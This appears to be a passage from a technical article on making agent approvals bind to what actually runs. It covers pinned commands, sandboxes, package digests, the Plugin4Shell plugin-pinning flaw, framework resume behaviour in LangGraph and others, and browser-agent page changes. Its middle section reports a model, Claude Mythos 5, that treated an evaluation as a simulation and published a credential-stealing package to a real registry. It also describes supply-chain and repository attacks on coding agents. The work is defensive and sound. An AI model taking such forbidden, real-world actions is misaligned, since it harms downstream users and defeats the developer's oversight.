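Naming the target in the command is simpler still. With `--context staging`, kubectl uses the staging entry in its settings whichever cluster is active, and the developer can see the target when she approves. However, someone could change the address that entry points to. Before running a command that could do serious damage, the harness should compare the cluster's address and identity with the ones on record.

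Program names need similar treatment. If the approved command begins with `/usr/bin/git`, the shell can't pick up another `git` from an earlier folder in the PATH. This fixes only the first program's location, because Git and build tools start other programs by name, so the harness should also set the PATH itself, using folders the agent can't write to. An update can still replace the program at a fixed path, and only a digest would reveal that.

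A clean environment extends this to other settings. The harness starts the command with a short list of environment variables instead of every variable in the user's session. Wang's test software passed the full environment to every run, which is one reason the runs weren't independent. With a clean environment, some scripts will fail because they need a network setting or password that isn't on the list. These failures are usually visible, and adding the missing variable to the list makes the dependency part of what the developer approves.

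For the commit, the harness could run the pre-commit hook before asking for approval, show the developer the changes that the commit would now contain, and then commit exactly those with hooks turned off. She would then see the notes in time to remove them. This is better than skipping the hook entirely with Git's `--no-verify` option, which would also have kept the notes out, but would lose the tests or password checks that many projects run in that hook.

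### Limiting and observing effects

All these measures depend on someone knowing which part of the environment matters. A sandbox doesn't, because it limits what a command can access, however the command tries to access it. Lecture slides from UT Austin treat what an agent can touch and when it must ask as separate questions for a permission system.

Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* describes Claude Code's sandbox for shell commands. The user chooses which files and network addresses commands may reach, and the operating system applies those limits to each command and any process that command starts. The University of Vermont's user guidance explains that permission rules act before a tool runs, while the sandbox limits apply whatever the command does. With suitable limits, an approved test command couldn't read a private file outside the project even if its script tried to.

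The sandbox needs both file and network limits. Anthropic warns that without network limits, a compromised agent could send out private keys, and that without file limits, it could escape the sandbox and gain network access. The shell sandbox doesn't cover Claude Code's other tools, so Anthropic considers it insufficient on its own for unattended work.

A sandbox would not have kept the notes out of the commit, because the agent needs to write to the project folder and the notes are in it. It also would not protect the live website if the agent is allowed to reach both clusters. Giving the agent a password that works only for staging would protect the website.

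People often find sandboxes too strict and turn them off. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) studied 290 public reports of agents misusing files in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*. In 41 of the reports, the sandbox was a poor fit for the work. Some sandboxes blocked builds and tests, and harnesses then offered to rerun the failed command without protection. Many projects may set no limits. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026) cites a survey of 10,008 repositories in which fewer than 1% of agent configuration files declared permission boundaries.

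Zhong and colleagues' system, YoloFS, lets commands run but holds their file changes in a separate area until the user accepts them. In 8 of 11 tasks with hidden side effects, the agent noticed the damage and undid it. In the other three, the changes looked to the agent like part of the task, but the user could still reject them. Reading a password can't be undone, so YoloFS asks the user before allowing access to sensitive files.

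*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Caper, a system that delays approval until a command's effects are known. Caper runs each shell command in an isolated container and records which files it changes, which secrets it reads and which network connections it tries to make. A language model then compares that record with the user's request and decides whether to allow the command. If it does, Caper keeps the result of that run. If not, Caper restores the container to its earlier state. Because the command runs only once, its effects on the container can't differ from those the model reviewed.

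One of their cases resembles the migration. A user asked for `make migrate`, but the project's instructions for that command also deleted three database tables. Claude Code's automatic approval mode allowed the command. Caper's record showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and the approver blocked it. The agent then made a backup and ran only the migration script.

Wu and colleagues tested Caper on 102 tasks in which a requested tool secretly deleted or overwrote a file. They paired each task with a safe version that used the same request and command. Harm occurred in 71.6% of the dangerous tasks without any approval and in 7.8% with Caper, which blocked 1.0% of the safe versions. When the same approver was given the conversation but not the effects, harm occurred in 17.6% of the dangerous tasks, and the approver blocked 61.8% of the safe versions because it couldn't tell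 harmful commands from harmless ones.

The researchers built these tasks themselves and ran each system once per task. None of the tools tried to detect the container so that they could behave well inside it and misbehave outside. A person, instead of the model, could read Caper's record, but would have to do so for every command.

Caper can undo only what happens inside its container, so Wu and colleagues switched off the network in their tests. A rehearsal of the kubectl command would therefore fail to connect, and the record would show the attempt but not which website was about to go offline.

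## Code fetched only when the command runs: plugins, packages and remote scripts

A snapshot can hold only what is on the machine when the harness takes it. Many commands that agents propose download code and run it immediately, so the developer approves them before the code has arrived. For example, `pip install X` downloads the newest suitable version of the Python package X from a public registry. If the publisher releases a new version between the approval and the run, the same command installs different code, even though no file in the project has changed.

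| What the developer approves | What decides which code arrives |
|---|---|
| A package with a version range, such as `X>=2.1` | The newest suitable release when the command runs |
| A package or container image labelled "latest" | The release that has the label at that moment |
| A script that the shell runs directly from a web address | Whatever the server sends in reply to that request |
| A plugin or build step named by a branch or tag | The commit that the branch or tag points to at that moment |
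| A connection to a remote tool server | Whatever the operator is running there at the time |

Reading a web script in a browser before approving it gives little assurance about what will run, because the browser and the shell download it separately and the server can send each a different script. The harness can avoid this by saving a copy of the script for the developer to read, then running that copy.

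Reading the project may not help either. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026) describes a demonstration by Mozilla's 0DIN team in which the repository looked clean, but routine setup steps led Claude Code to fetch and run code from elsewhere. That code opened a remote connection into the developer's machine.

In an extreme case, the package doesn't exist yet when the user approves the command. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) describes an incident that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026. During a cybersecurity evaluation, its model Claude Mythos 5 came across setup instructions that named a nonexistent Python package. In its reasoning, the model treated the environment as a simulation, and it published a package with credential-stealing code under that name in the real registry. The package was available for about an hour,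 and 15 systems downloaded and ran it. A developer who had approved an install command with that name a day earlier would have had nothing to inspect. A harness that looked up the name before asking her could have refused the command.

### Tags and full commit hashes

GitHub Actions runs automated jobs, such as tests and deployments, for a repository. A job can use ready-made steps, called actions, from other people's repositories, and it refers to each one by a branch, tag or commit hash. Red Hat Developer (2026) points out that if a job names a branch such as main, every run executes whatever is on that branch at the time, often with access to tokens and cloud passwords. Anyone with sufficient access to the action's repository can also move a tag such as v3 to a different commit, even though the tag looks like a fixed version number.

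On May 19, 2026, attackers moved every tag of the action actions-cool/issues-helper to a commit that stole credentials from the jobs that ran it. According to VentureBeat, this commit wasn't part of the action's normal history, and only jobs that named the full hash of a known-good commit were unaffected. Git computes the hash from the commit's files and history, so moving a tag doesn't change which commit a hash identifies. Users who relied on a tag would have seen the same line in their job files before and after the attack.

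The hash has to come from before the attack, because a team that looked up the tag on May 20 and copied its hash would have pinned the malicious commit. A hash also doesn't keep the code available. GitHub later disabled access to the repository, which presumably also stopped jobs with a correct hash unless their owners had kept a copy.

### Plugin4Shell: pins that the agents did not check

Coding agents can install plugins, which bundle instructions, scripts and connections to tools. A plugin marketplace lists where the agent can fetch each one. To stop a plugin from changing after review, the marketplace can pin it by recording the 40-character hash of the commit that a reviewer accepted.

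*Plugin4Shell*, published by the security company AIR on September 17, 2026, found that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI didn't enforce these pins. Each agent requested the pinned commit but never checked which commit it received. Someone who controlled the plugin's repository could therefore make the agent install other code while the pin still appeared to work. The plugin ran with all of the user's access.

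*Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) describes a one-line fix: after fetching the plugin, the agent identifies the commit that is actually in the folder and stops unless it matches the pinned hash. Without this check, the agent could request the pinned commit and receive a different one without detecting the change.

The flaw could also affect plugins that users had already installed. Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026) explains that Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default. When a marketplace moves its pin to a newer commit, the agent fetches the plugin again, and the wrong code can arrive without the user doing anything.

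Automatic updates are a kind of standing grant, because the user approves one installation and the agent then installs whichever later versions the marketplace specifies. With the flaw fixed, the agent installs the specified version, but the user still hasn't approved it. Trent recommends turning off automatic updates where an agent doesn't fully verify what it installs.

An attacker must control the plugin's repository, and can gain that control by publishing a useful plugin and changing it later or by taking over someone else's. AIR's earlier research suggests that both are realistic. The company built a malicious skill, a bundle of instructions and scripts for an agent, that reached more than 26,000 agents. It also reported that 925 skills in active use, reaching 134,000 agents, had been hijacked through their repositories.

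AIR sells a plugin marketplace and a filtering product, so it has a commercial interest in presenting the flaw as serious. It says customers using both were not affected. Its figure of "millions" refers to agents exposed to the flaw, not to known victims. OpenAI's public changelog also describes the missing check, which supports AIR's central finding.

### How the vendors responded

AIR found the flaw in May 2026, built working demonstrations against all four agents, and told the vendors in June. Anthropic fixed it in Claude Code 2.1.179. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) dates that release to June 16 and reports that none of its nine release notes mentions the fix. As with Cursor's fix, users who rely on release notes to decide when to update had no sign that this update was important.

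OpenAI fixed Codex in version 0.146.0, which lists the change as "Verify Git plugin SHA checkouts" in its changelog. AIR confirmed the fix on August 12. Google told AIR on August 4 that it was retiring Gemini CLI and would not repair it, and it advises users to move to Antigravity. According to Help Net Security, Antigravity lacks the pinning system that the flaw affects. It therefore avoids this failure, but its users have no such pins to keep a plugin at its reviewed version.

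Microsoft, which owns GitHub, had not released a fix for Copilot when AIR published. Digital Matters checked Copilot's changelog on September 27 and found no fix listed. According to ilsoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI*, GitHub replied that its platform blocks the repository setup the flaw depends on. The researchers object that Copilot also accepts plugins from other hosts. GitHub's block doesn't cover those plugins, but a comparison after download works wherever the plugin comes from.

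A marketplace could also accept only plugins hosted on GitHub. AIR notes that this would exclude hosts that the agents officially support and would not protect Gemini CLI, which has a different version of the flaw. Only the agent can make the final comparison, because it fetches the code.

Digital Matters also found no entry for the flaw in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, and no advisory from any of the four vendors. So companies that scan their machines for catalogued flaws may not find out that they are running an affected version.

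Many plugins may have no pinned version to check. Red Hat Developer describes Claude Code plugins as having no version pinning or content hash, so anyone who reinstalls one gets whatever is on the repository's main branch. This conflicts with AIR's account of pinned marketplaces, probably because pinning is optional. Red Hat Developer adds that a plugin's instructions can call a command, which calls a script, which contacts a tool server. The user approves only the installation, not each of these steps.

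### From "install X" to a list of files

Suppose migrate.py needs package X, and the agent proposes `pip install "X>=2.1"`. Before asking the developer, the harness can work out what the command would install at that moment, download those files to a store that the agent can't write to, and compute a digest of each. In this invented example, the request she sees at 10:00 contains:

| Package | Version | Reason | Digest of the file (shortened) |
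|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2.4.1 | The agent asked for it | 7c1e…a902 |
| Y | 1.9.0 | X needs it | 04bd…5e77 |
| Z | 0.7.3 | Y needs it | e93a…1c48 |

The original command named one package, but she is now deciding about three. The digests mean nothing to her and are there for the harness to check later. To decide, she needs to know who publishes each package, when this version came out and what has changed since the last version she approved. If Z appeared yesterday from an unknown publisher, she can ask the agent to find an alternative.

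When she approves, the harness saves the list with the approval. At 11:00 it checks each file's digest and then installs exactly these files. pip's `--require-hashes` option supports this by refusing any package, including an indirect dependency such as Z, that lacks an exact version and a digest. If the publisher of X released version 2.5.0 at 10:30, the harness still installs 2.4.1. If the file for version 2.4.1 no longer matches its digest, the installation stops and the developer gets a new request.

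The digest matters even when the version is exact, because a publisher or registry assigns the version number, which could in principle refer to different files at different times. The harness computes the digest from the file itself.

Finding the versions before asking for approval can itself run unapproved code. Python packages come as ready-built files or as source code, and pip may have to run a source package's build code to learn which other packages it needs. A harness can avoid this by accepting only ready-built files, or contain the risk by finding the versions on an isolated machine.

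A lockfile is a list like this kept in a project's files. npm, the JavaScript package manager, records exact versions and digests in one. The usual command, `npm install`, can update the lockfile, but `npm ci` installs only what the lockfile lists and stops if the lockfile doesn't match the project's declared requirements. An agent that is supposed to install approved packages should use `npm ci`.

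A colleague or an agent can also edit the lockfile while the request is waiting. The approval should therefore include a digest of the lockfile, and the harness should check the file against it before the run. Otherwise, someone could replace both a package's version and its digest in the lockfile, and the installer's checks would still pass.

Strict lists sometimes block packages that nobody has tampered with. A package with compiled parts often has separate files for macOS, Windows and Linux. A list made on the developer's Mac may not contain the digest of the file that a Linux server needs, and the installation will stop. The harness should resolve the list for the machine that will run the command, or record an approved digest for each operating system.

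### What a correct pin leaves open

A digest can confirm that a file is the one on the list, but not that the file is safe. Trent describes an intrusion that the security firm Mandiant reported in September 2026, in which an attacker took over an active coding-assistant session at a software company. The assistant recommended a poisoned Python package, which stole access tokens and source code. The attacker then released a worm that spread to roughly 100 internal repositories. If the developer had approved that package with its digest, the harness would still have installed the poisoned file. An internal registry that offers only reviewed packages is a better defence here, provided the agent can't install from anywhere else.

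Packages can also download more code during installation or when a program first uses them. The lockfile contains the package's digest but not the digests of these downloads. npm's `--ignore-scripts` option skips installation scripts like the one in the Vite case, but some packages need them to build or fetch a compiled part.

A more general remedy is to separate downloading from installing. The harness first fetches and checks every file on the approved list, then installs from its own store with the network switched off. A script that tries to download anything else will fail, and the developer can decide whether to add that file to the list. She should also restrict network access when the program runs, because a package that downloads nothing during installation can still fetch code on first use.

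Uninstalling a malicious package may not undo the changes it made. Trent notes that one family of malware has added startup commands to the settings of Claude Code and the code editor VS Code, where they remain after the package is removed.

Like a fixed container image, a pinned package keeps any security flaw until someone updates it. Developers may put this off, especially if every update means reading a long approval request. An agent can prepare the new list and summarise the differences so the developer has less to review. The summary should come from comparing the files, not from the agent's memory of them.

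Waiting a few days before accepting new releases gives others time to discover a malicious one. A one-day delay would have kept out the package that Mythos 5 published, because it was available for only about an hour. A delay is dangerous when a release fixes a flaw that attackers are already exploiting, so teams need a quick way to approve urgent fixes.

### Remote tool servers

When a tool server is remote, the harness may have no code to pin, because the server runs on someone else's machine and the developer's configuration contains only its address. Cursor's repaired check requires new approval after any change to the configuration, but an update to the server wouldn't trigger the check because the address stays the same.

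The harness can at least check the list of tools that the server sends to the agent. Under MCP, this list gives each tool's name, description and expected arguments, and the model uses it to choose its actions. If a customer-lookup tool takes an account number when the developer approves it but later requires the customer's full record, the agent may start sending much more data. To catch this, the harness can put the list into canonical form, save its digest with the approval, and compare that digest with a new one each time the server sends the list. If the two differ, the harness should show the developer what changed before passing the new list to the model.

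The operator can also change what a tool does without changing its description. A lookup service might start keeping copies of every request, and nothing the agent receives would reveal it. Some operators offer numbered versions, but the user has to trust them not to change the old ones.

If the operator publishes the server's code, the developer can run her own copy at a fixed version and check its digest, as she would for any other package. If not, she can restrict the server's access, as with the staging-only password. For example, she can give a customer-lookup service read-only access so that no later version of it can edit records.

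## Tool calls rebuilt after approval: LangGraph, the OpenAI Agents SDK and other frameworks

In most of the cases so far, the approved call stayed the same while the files, settings or packages behind it changed. The call itself can also change if the harness stops while it waits for an answer and resumes the run later. Many developers use a framework for this part of the harness, a library that supplies the loop around the model and the pause for approval. The way the framework resumes a run determines which call executes after the person approves.

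### How a framework pauses and resumes

An answer may take hours, and a process that stays open all that time can crash or get in the way of an update. A framework therefore saves the state of the run, including the conversation so far and any pending tool calls, and lets the process end. When the answer arrives, a new process, perhaps on another machine, loads the state and continues. It can then do one of three things:

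- run the call that it saved when it asked;
- run whatever call is in the saved state now, which may have changed during the wait;
- repeat the step that produced the call, so that the model writes a new one.

Only the first ensures that the call the person approved is the one that runs.

OpenAI's Agents SDK, a library for building agents, takes the first approach. *Human-in-the-loop*, a guide to the JavaScript version, explains that a run pauses when a tool needs approval and returns a list of the pending calls. The application can save the state to a file or database, shut down, and later resume from where it stopped. Calls that have an answer can go ahead while the others stay pending.

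LangGraph, a framework from the company LangChain, leaves more to the developer. A LangGraph program is a graph whose nodes are functions that might call the model, run a tool or ask a person a question. A node asks by calling the `interrupt` function. LangGraph then saves the graph's state and waits indefinitely for someone to resume the run with an answer.

According to LangChain's documentation, LangGraph reruns the whole node from its beginning instead of continuing from the line where it stopped. When the node reaches `interrupt` for the second time, the function returns the person's answer and does not pause.

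### When the model writes the call again

Suppose a developer asks an agent to free up disk space on the staging server. A single LangGraph node gets a tool call from the model, requests the developer's approval, and then runs the call. At 10:00 the model generates `delete_backups(server="staging", older_than_days=90)`, and the node shows her the call and pauses. When she approves it at 11:00, LangGraph restarts the node from the beginning, so the node calls the model again. This time the model generates `older_than_days=30`. `interrupt` returns her approval of the first call, and the node runs the second, which also deletes backups 30 to 90 days old that she never agreed to delete.

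LangGraph raises no error, because it matches answers to questions by their order within the node. The reviewer's answer goes to the first `interrupt`, even if its question has changed since she saw it.

The fix is to call the model in one node and ask for approval in the next. Only the second node restarts, and it reads the call from the saved state. LangChain recommends a similar separation for side effects, such as creating a record, which could otherwise happen twice. *Graph-Based Agentic AI with LangGraph* (2026) uses this layout for high-risk policy questions, with one node drafting the decision, another scoring its risk, and a third pausing for a reviewer. LangGraph also lets developers put the pause inside the tool function. By then the model has written the call, so restarting the tool doesn't produce a new call.

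Developers can easily miss that LangGraph reruns a node's earlier code when it resumes after a pause. In *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume*, a post on LangChain's forum, Anthony describes a team whose nodes did work before the pause for a person to verify. That work was supposed to run exactly once. The reply explains that the restart is intentional and that a node has no supported way to tell whether it is being resumed. It suggests splitting the node or saving a marker in the state. The team decided to split its nodes, though Anthony had complained that this felt like "ceremony forced by the runtime".

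It is unclear how often a model would write a materially different call. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a similar case in *ACRFence*. They had an agent make a simulated bank transfer, then restored the agent to a point before the transfer. In all ten trials the transfer went through twice, because the agent gave the second request a new reference number and the bank used that number to detect duplicates. Ten runs without a restore produced no duplicates. Zheng and colleagues add that rounding differences in graphics chips can change a model's output even at temperature zero, the setting that should make it most predictable.

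But a reference number is meant to differ for each new request, so these trials don't measure how often a model would change an amount or a recipient. Saving the original call takes so little effort that it's worth doing even if such changes are rare.

### The audit of ten runtimes

Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, examined whether anyone could change a saved call before it ran. Their October audit covers ten runtimes, their term for frameworks and similar libraries. They wrote one test program for each and replaced the model with a stub that returns fixed output. The results therefore don't depend on what a model writes, but the audit can't detect the problem in the backup example, where the model's output changes.

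The researchers separated three kinds of people or programs that might change the call:

- the approver, whose edits they counted as legitimate;
- anyone who can use the framework's documented way of resuming a run;
- anyone who can write to the database or other store that holds the saved state.

A runtime passed if neither of the last two could change the arguments, partly passed if changing them required access to the store, and failed if resuming the run was enough to change them.

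They also tried to reuse each approval, including after a rollback, which restores an earlier copy of the run's saved state.

The audit ran nine of the ten runtimes. The tenth, OpenClaw, needs a real model to run, so the researchers read its released code instead and left it out of the counts. The smolagents library has no built-in approval. CrewAI and AutoGen each have a general way to ask a person for input as well as a specific approval step, but only the approval steps gave a measurable result. Of the eight approval steps measured, three kept the approved arguments, one kept them partly, and four did not.

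| Runtime | Version | Kept the approved arguments | Ran the call only once |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | 0.23.1 | Yes | Not after a rollback |
| AutoGen AgentChat, code approval | 0.7.5 | Yes | Yes |
| MCP Python SDK | 2.3.0 | Yes | Not applicable |
| Google ADK | 2.12.0 | Partly | Not after a rollback |
| LangGraph | 1.2.15 | No | Not after a rollback |
| Agno | 3.1.3 | No | Not after a rollback |
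| Pydantic AI | 2.56.0 | No | Not after a rollback |
| CrewAI, approval before a tool call | 1.15.27 | No (low severity) | Yes |

OpenAI's SDK passed because it ties each call's identifier to one exact set of arguments and rejects a resumed run that contains different arguments under that identifier. AutoGen's approval step runs exactly the code the person approved. MCP keeps the arguments on the server, so whoever answers the question can't alter them. However, the server also writes the question, and in another of the researchers' tests two different payments produced identical requests, so the MCP result doesn't mean that the person knows what she is approving.

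Google's ADK rejected all five mismatched confirmations that the researchers sent through its normal interface, but someone with write access to the session store could change the arguments. LangGraph and Agno ran whatever arguments were in the saved state when they resumed, even when the answer was a plain "approve". Pydantic AI took the arguments from a message history supplied by the calling program. CrewAI lets developers attach several hooks to a tool call, and a later hook could alter arguments an earlier one approved. Running the approval hook last would help.

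According to Kodathala and colleagues, earlier security research had already documented substituted calls in released agent products. They tested three versions of Agno, two of them released after the range previously reported as affected, and all three failed the test of whether a call keeps its approved arguments. Agno 3.1.3 stopped an approved call from running twice in the ordinary case, but the two older versions did not.

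### What the OpenAI result doesn't cover

The comparison in OpenAI's SDK protects a decision about one call. The SDK also offers an "always approve" option, which would cover every later `delete_backups` call in the same run, including one with 30 days instead of 90. The SDK stores this choice in the run's state, so it still applies after the application restarts.

An application update during the wait can also change what the function named in a saved call does, even though the approved arguments still match. For long waits, OpenAI recommends storing a version number with the saved state and keeping the old version of the SDK installed alongside the new one, so that each run resumes with the code it started with.

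An application can also supply fresh context, such as settings and connections, when it resumes a run. If `delete_backups` took the server's address from that context instead of from its arguments, it could delete backups on a different server. As in the kubectl example, naming the target in the call fixes this, and it also lets the SDK compare the target.

### One approval, two runs

The audit could measure single use in seven rows, and in five of them an approved call ran twice after a rollback. These frameworks record in the run's own state that an approval has been used. Suppose the state saved at 11:00 contains an approved but unsent email. At 11:01 the framework sends the email and updates the state. At 11:05 the server fails, and an operator restores the 11:00 copy. That copy still lists the email as approved and unsent, so the framework sends it again.

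The approval itself has no one-time identifier or expiry date that could reveal the repeat. A list of used approvals would catch it if the list were stored separately and not rolled back with the run. The AutoGen and CrewAI approval steps avoided the problem by asking again for every call, so a repeated run would have produced a second request.

An approved action can also repeat without a rollback. If a developer's click doesn't get a response in time, a web server may send it again, and two processes may then resume the same run at once. *Resume Means Resume* (Khan, 2026) tested this on LangGraph 1.2.9, a slightly older version than the one in the audit. When two processes gave the same answer to the same pause, the approved action ran twice in all ten repetitions, and with sixteen processes it ran sixteen times.

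This happens because LangGraph doesn't durably record the answer as used until the step has finished. If a step waits ten seconds for a payment service, another process can use the same approval for about ten seconds. Once the run had finished, sending the answer again had no effect. Khan also built a fix that requires each process to claim the approval in a shared database before the step begins. Every time two processes tried to use the same approval, one ran the action and the other received an error.

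Khan also found that LangGraph can ignore a changed decision. LangGraph lets a developer return to an earlier saved point and continue from there, for instance to try a different answer. When Khan returned to a pause that had already received "yes" and answered "no", LangGraph ignored the "no" and returned the result of the first answer. In a test with a real model, an edited decision caused the tool to run again with the old value. The same fault appeared in all 80 repeat runs with two Claude models. Khan traces it to a rule that makes it safe to send the same answer twice. LangGraph keeps using the first answer it recorded for that pause, even when the second one is different.

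These duplicates can be hard to spot. In the two-process test, LangGraph recorded only one run of the action. In CrewAI 1.15.2, restoring a saved run repeated a finished step, contrary to the documentation, but the final state still looked correct. Khan found both duplicates only because the tests kept a separate log of every action.

Khan's paper is a single-author preprint and its code was not yet public, so other researchers still need to confirm the results. They are consistent with a survey by Zheng and colleagues, who reviewed public reports about 12 agent frameworks and coding tools and found problems with repeated calls or leftover effects in every one, including a report that Claude Code ran a tool twice after approval. None of the 12 guaranteed that a tool call would run exactly once. The survey counts reports, so it is weak evidence of how often the problems occur.

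The frameworks handle crashes better while a run is waiting for approval. Khan also killed the process during that wait in the three frameworks that can hold a run in that state. In all three, the approval request survived and the action ran once after approval.

### What frameworks leave to the developer

Framework makers have good reasons to let a pending call change. A developer who sees `older_than_days=30` and wants 90 should be able to correct the number instead of rejecting the call and hoping the model does better next time. LangChain documents such editing as a feature. In *SemaClaw* (2026), a design for personal agents, the user can approve, deny or modify a call. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* reports that the coding agent Devin and Microsoft's Agent Framework let reviewers attach comments or changes to an approval.

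A framework also runs inside an application that handles logins and permissions. LangGraph's result in the audit matters little when a developer runs an agent alone on her laptop, because nobody else can normally resume her runs. It matters much more in a company service where several people and agents can reach the same saved runs.

Kodathala and colleagues accept much of this. They say they tested each runtime's documented approval feature, not everything a careful team could build with it. Such a team could close several of the gaps by giving each approval a one-time identifier and allowing only a trusted service to resume runs. The researchers didn't contact the maintainers.

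The argument is convincing for edits by the approver, but less so for changes that nobody reviews. A framework can compare a tool call's arguments with the ones it showed the approver without identifying who is resuming the run, and OpenAI's SDK already does this.

From version 1.2.12, LangGraph developers can close part of the gap by specifying what form an answer must take. If a node accepts only "yes" or "no", the answer can't supply new arguments. The saved state can still change, so the application also needs to control who can write to the database, and the agent's own tools should not have that access.

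### Running the call that the person saw

The repair follows the order of events:

1. **Save the exact call before asking.** The record should contain the tool's name and every argument, including defaults that the model left out. The harness should keep it where the agent can't write, and show the person this record instead of the agent's description of it.
2. **Give the call an identifier.** The answer should carry the same identifier, so that a "yes" to one pending call can't reach another. It should also have an expiry time, because a LangGraph run will otherwise wait for an answer indefinitely.
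3. **Resume without calling the model.** The harness loads the saved call by its identifier and passes it to the tool.
4. **Compare the arguments just before the tool runs.** This catches changes that a hook, an update or an edit to the saved state has made in the meantime.
5. **Ask again if anything differs.** The changed call gets a new identifier, and the old approval doesn't apply to it.

The same procedure works when the approver edits the call. The harness saves the edited call as a new record, shows her the final version, and treats her confirmation as approval of that version.

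In the backup example, the harness would load the call with 90 days and run it, so the model could not write 30 instead. If the disk were still too full afterwards, the agent could propose deleting more backups, and the developer could approve or reject that separately.

Kodathala and colleagues recommend running the stored call, never the version that the agent submits later, and their own defence, Agent Step-Up, enforces this rule. *Agent-First Tool APIs* (Pan and Hou, 2026) describes a similar design, mentioned earlier, which saves a pending call while the agent does other work. The system manages work orders through 85 tools, 20 of which need approval. It saves the call with a risk assessment and the records that the parameters refer to. If an agent asks for a repair at "the downtown branch", the system identifies the shop before it requests approval and saves that shop's record with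 the call, so the phrase can't be matched to a different shop later.

Pan and Hou say that restoring the saved call prevents "parameter drift", meaning changes to the parameters during the wait for approval. That is a reasonable conclusion from the design, but they didn't test it. In their experiment, an agent completed 88% of 50 tasks with this kind of interface and 64% with a conventional one, and they reported no measure of whether a restored call ever differed from the approved one. SemaClaw also saves the tool's name and arguments before asking for approval, along with the agent's reasons for the call.

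To prevent a second run, the harness has to mark the identifier as used in a shared database before it starts the tool, in a single operation that only one process can complete. Saving the call or comparing its arguments doesn't prevent a second run. If the process crashes right after marking the identifier, the harness can't determine whether the email was sent. Trying again might send it twice, and giving up might mean it is never sent.

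The receiving system can resolve this by detecting repeated requests. Pan and Hou's tools compute a key from selected parameters and, if the same key arrives again within 24 hours, return the earlier result without acting again. This works only if the retry uses the same parameters, which is another reason to reuse the saved call. In Zheng and colleagues' trials, the bank's check failed because the agent had written a new reference number. A key can also block a new request that looks like a repeat. If a shop has two identical faults on the same day, the system may not create the second work order unless the key includes something that distinguishes the faults.

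A saved call can also become outdated. LangChain advises developers to recheck prices, stock levels and policies after a long pause, before the agent changes anything. If the new information makes the approved call a bad idea, the harness can let the model write a new one, as long as the harness asks the person to approve that call too.

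## Pages and records that change before the agent acts: browser agents and conditional execution

Prices and other details that a saved call depends on can change while the call is waiting, and on web pages they often change within seconds. In *Atomicity for Agents*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested browser agents, which read websites and click, type and fill in forms for a user.

A browser agent captures the page as a screenshot, the structured text behind it, or both. A model chooses an action from this capture, and the agent carries it out on the live page. Jiang and colleagues report that the model takes 5 to 15 seconds per step. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* reports a similar range for desktop tasks, from 3.18 to 13.23 seconds. The page keeps changing in the meantime. On the Forbes homepage, for example, an advertisement loads late and partly covers the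 spot where a reader would click to continue. A person would notice the advertisement, but an agent that chose its click from the earlier capture can open the advertiser's site.

Nobody approves individual clicks in these tests, so the gap lasts only as long as the model's planning.

### Ten agents on changing pages

Jiang and colleagues tested ten open-source agents on 14 cases. They built nine of the pages themselves and scheduled a change on each. The other five cases used eBay, Amazon, Yahoo Finance, CoinMarketCap and Google Sheets, which change on their own. In each case, one of three things happens while the agent is planning:

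- the layout changes, as when a pop-up covers a button or a carousel moves on to another product;
- the data changes, as when a ticket rises from $500 to $700 although the user set a limit of $600;
- something expires, such as a one-time login code.

All ten agents failed every case in which data changed or something expired. Seven also failed every layout case. The other three, Agent-E, WebVoyager and Browser-Use, select a button through the page's structure instead of its position on the screen. They therefore still click the right button if it moves, and if it disappears, the action usually fails without clicking anything else.

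In Bishop and Dilger's terms, a screen position is like a file name, and a reference to the button itself is like a file descriptor. The reference fixes which button the agent clicks, but the price of the ticket can still change before the click.

Some of the failures would do little harm. On Yahoo Finance and CoinMarketCap, the agent had to report the current price, and it failed if the price on the page had changed by the time it answered. Those prices update every few seconds, so an agent that needs at least five seconds will often fail. The tests show that these agents had no reliable protection against such changes, but they don't measure how often the changes cause trouble in everyday use.

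### A check just before the click

Jiang and colleagues propose a check that doesn't require retraining the model:

1. When the agent captures the page, a monitor starts recording changes with two standard browser functions. One reports elements that appear or disappear, new text, and changes to important attributes, such as a link's destination. The other reports changes in the size of visible elements.
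2. The monitor keeps recording while the model plans.
3. Immediately before the action, a validator reads the record.
4. If the record is empty, the agent acts. Otherwise it drops the action and alerts the user.

The researchers added the check to a sample agent from OpenAI that had failed all 14 cases, and ran each case ten times. The agent then took no wrong actions. Warning the agent about page updates in its prompt made no difference, because it still acted on its earlier view of the page. The check added less than 0.05 seconds per step.

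This measure counts wrong actions and ignores whether the agent finishes the task, so an agent that always stopped would score just as well. In the login case, the check can keep the agent from submitting an expired code, but it doesn't make the agent fast enough to submit the code before it expires.

The monitor's main weakness is false alarms. It ignores cosmetic changes such as a new background colour, but any change it records stops the action, so a new advertisement at the bottom of the page could block a click at the top. On a homepage with a constantly turning carousel, the agent might never get to click. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that many sites change often for harmless reasons, but they didn't measure how often the monitor stopped an action unnecessarily. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* describes a check that compares screenshots and open windows instead.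 In tests, it raised no false alarms but missed almost every change that left no visible trace.

Jiang and colleagues' check also leaves about 0.13 seconds between the validator's reading and the click. Suppose planning takes between a and b seconds, with every duration equally likely, and the remaining interval lasts w seconds. If w is less than b − a, a page update at a given moment has at most a w/(b − a) chance of falling within the interval. For planning times of 10 to 15 seconds, that is 0.13/5, or 2.6%. When the researchers tried to hit the interval, they succeeded 2 times in 1,000 with a fixed delay and 3 times in 1,000 with random delays. These rates may be below the formula's maximum because real planning times don't stay within two limits.

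The browser would have to check and click in one step to remove the interval. Jiang and colleagues suggest that browsers could accept a click together with a precondition, such as an unchanged digest of the button's attributes. This would catch changes on the page, but not changes on the server that the page doesn't yet show. If a shop raises a price and the page hasn't refreshed, every check in the browser will pass. The shop's server can still catch the change if the form includes the price the user saw and the server refuses the order when the current price differs.

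### Comparing and changing in one step

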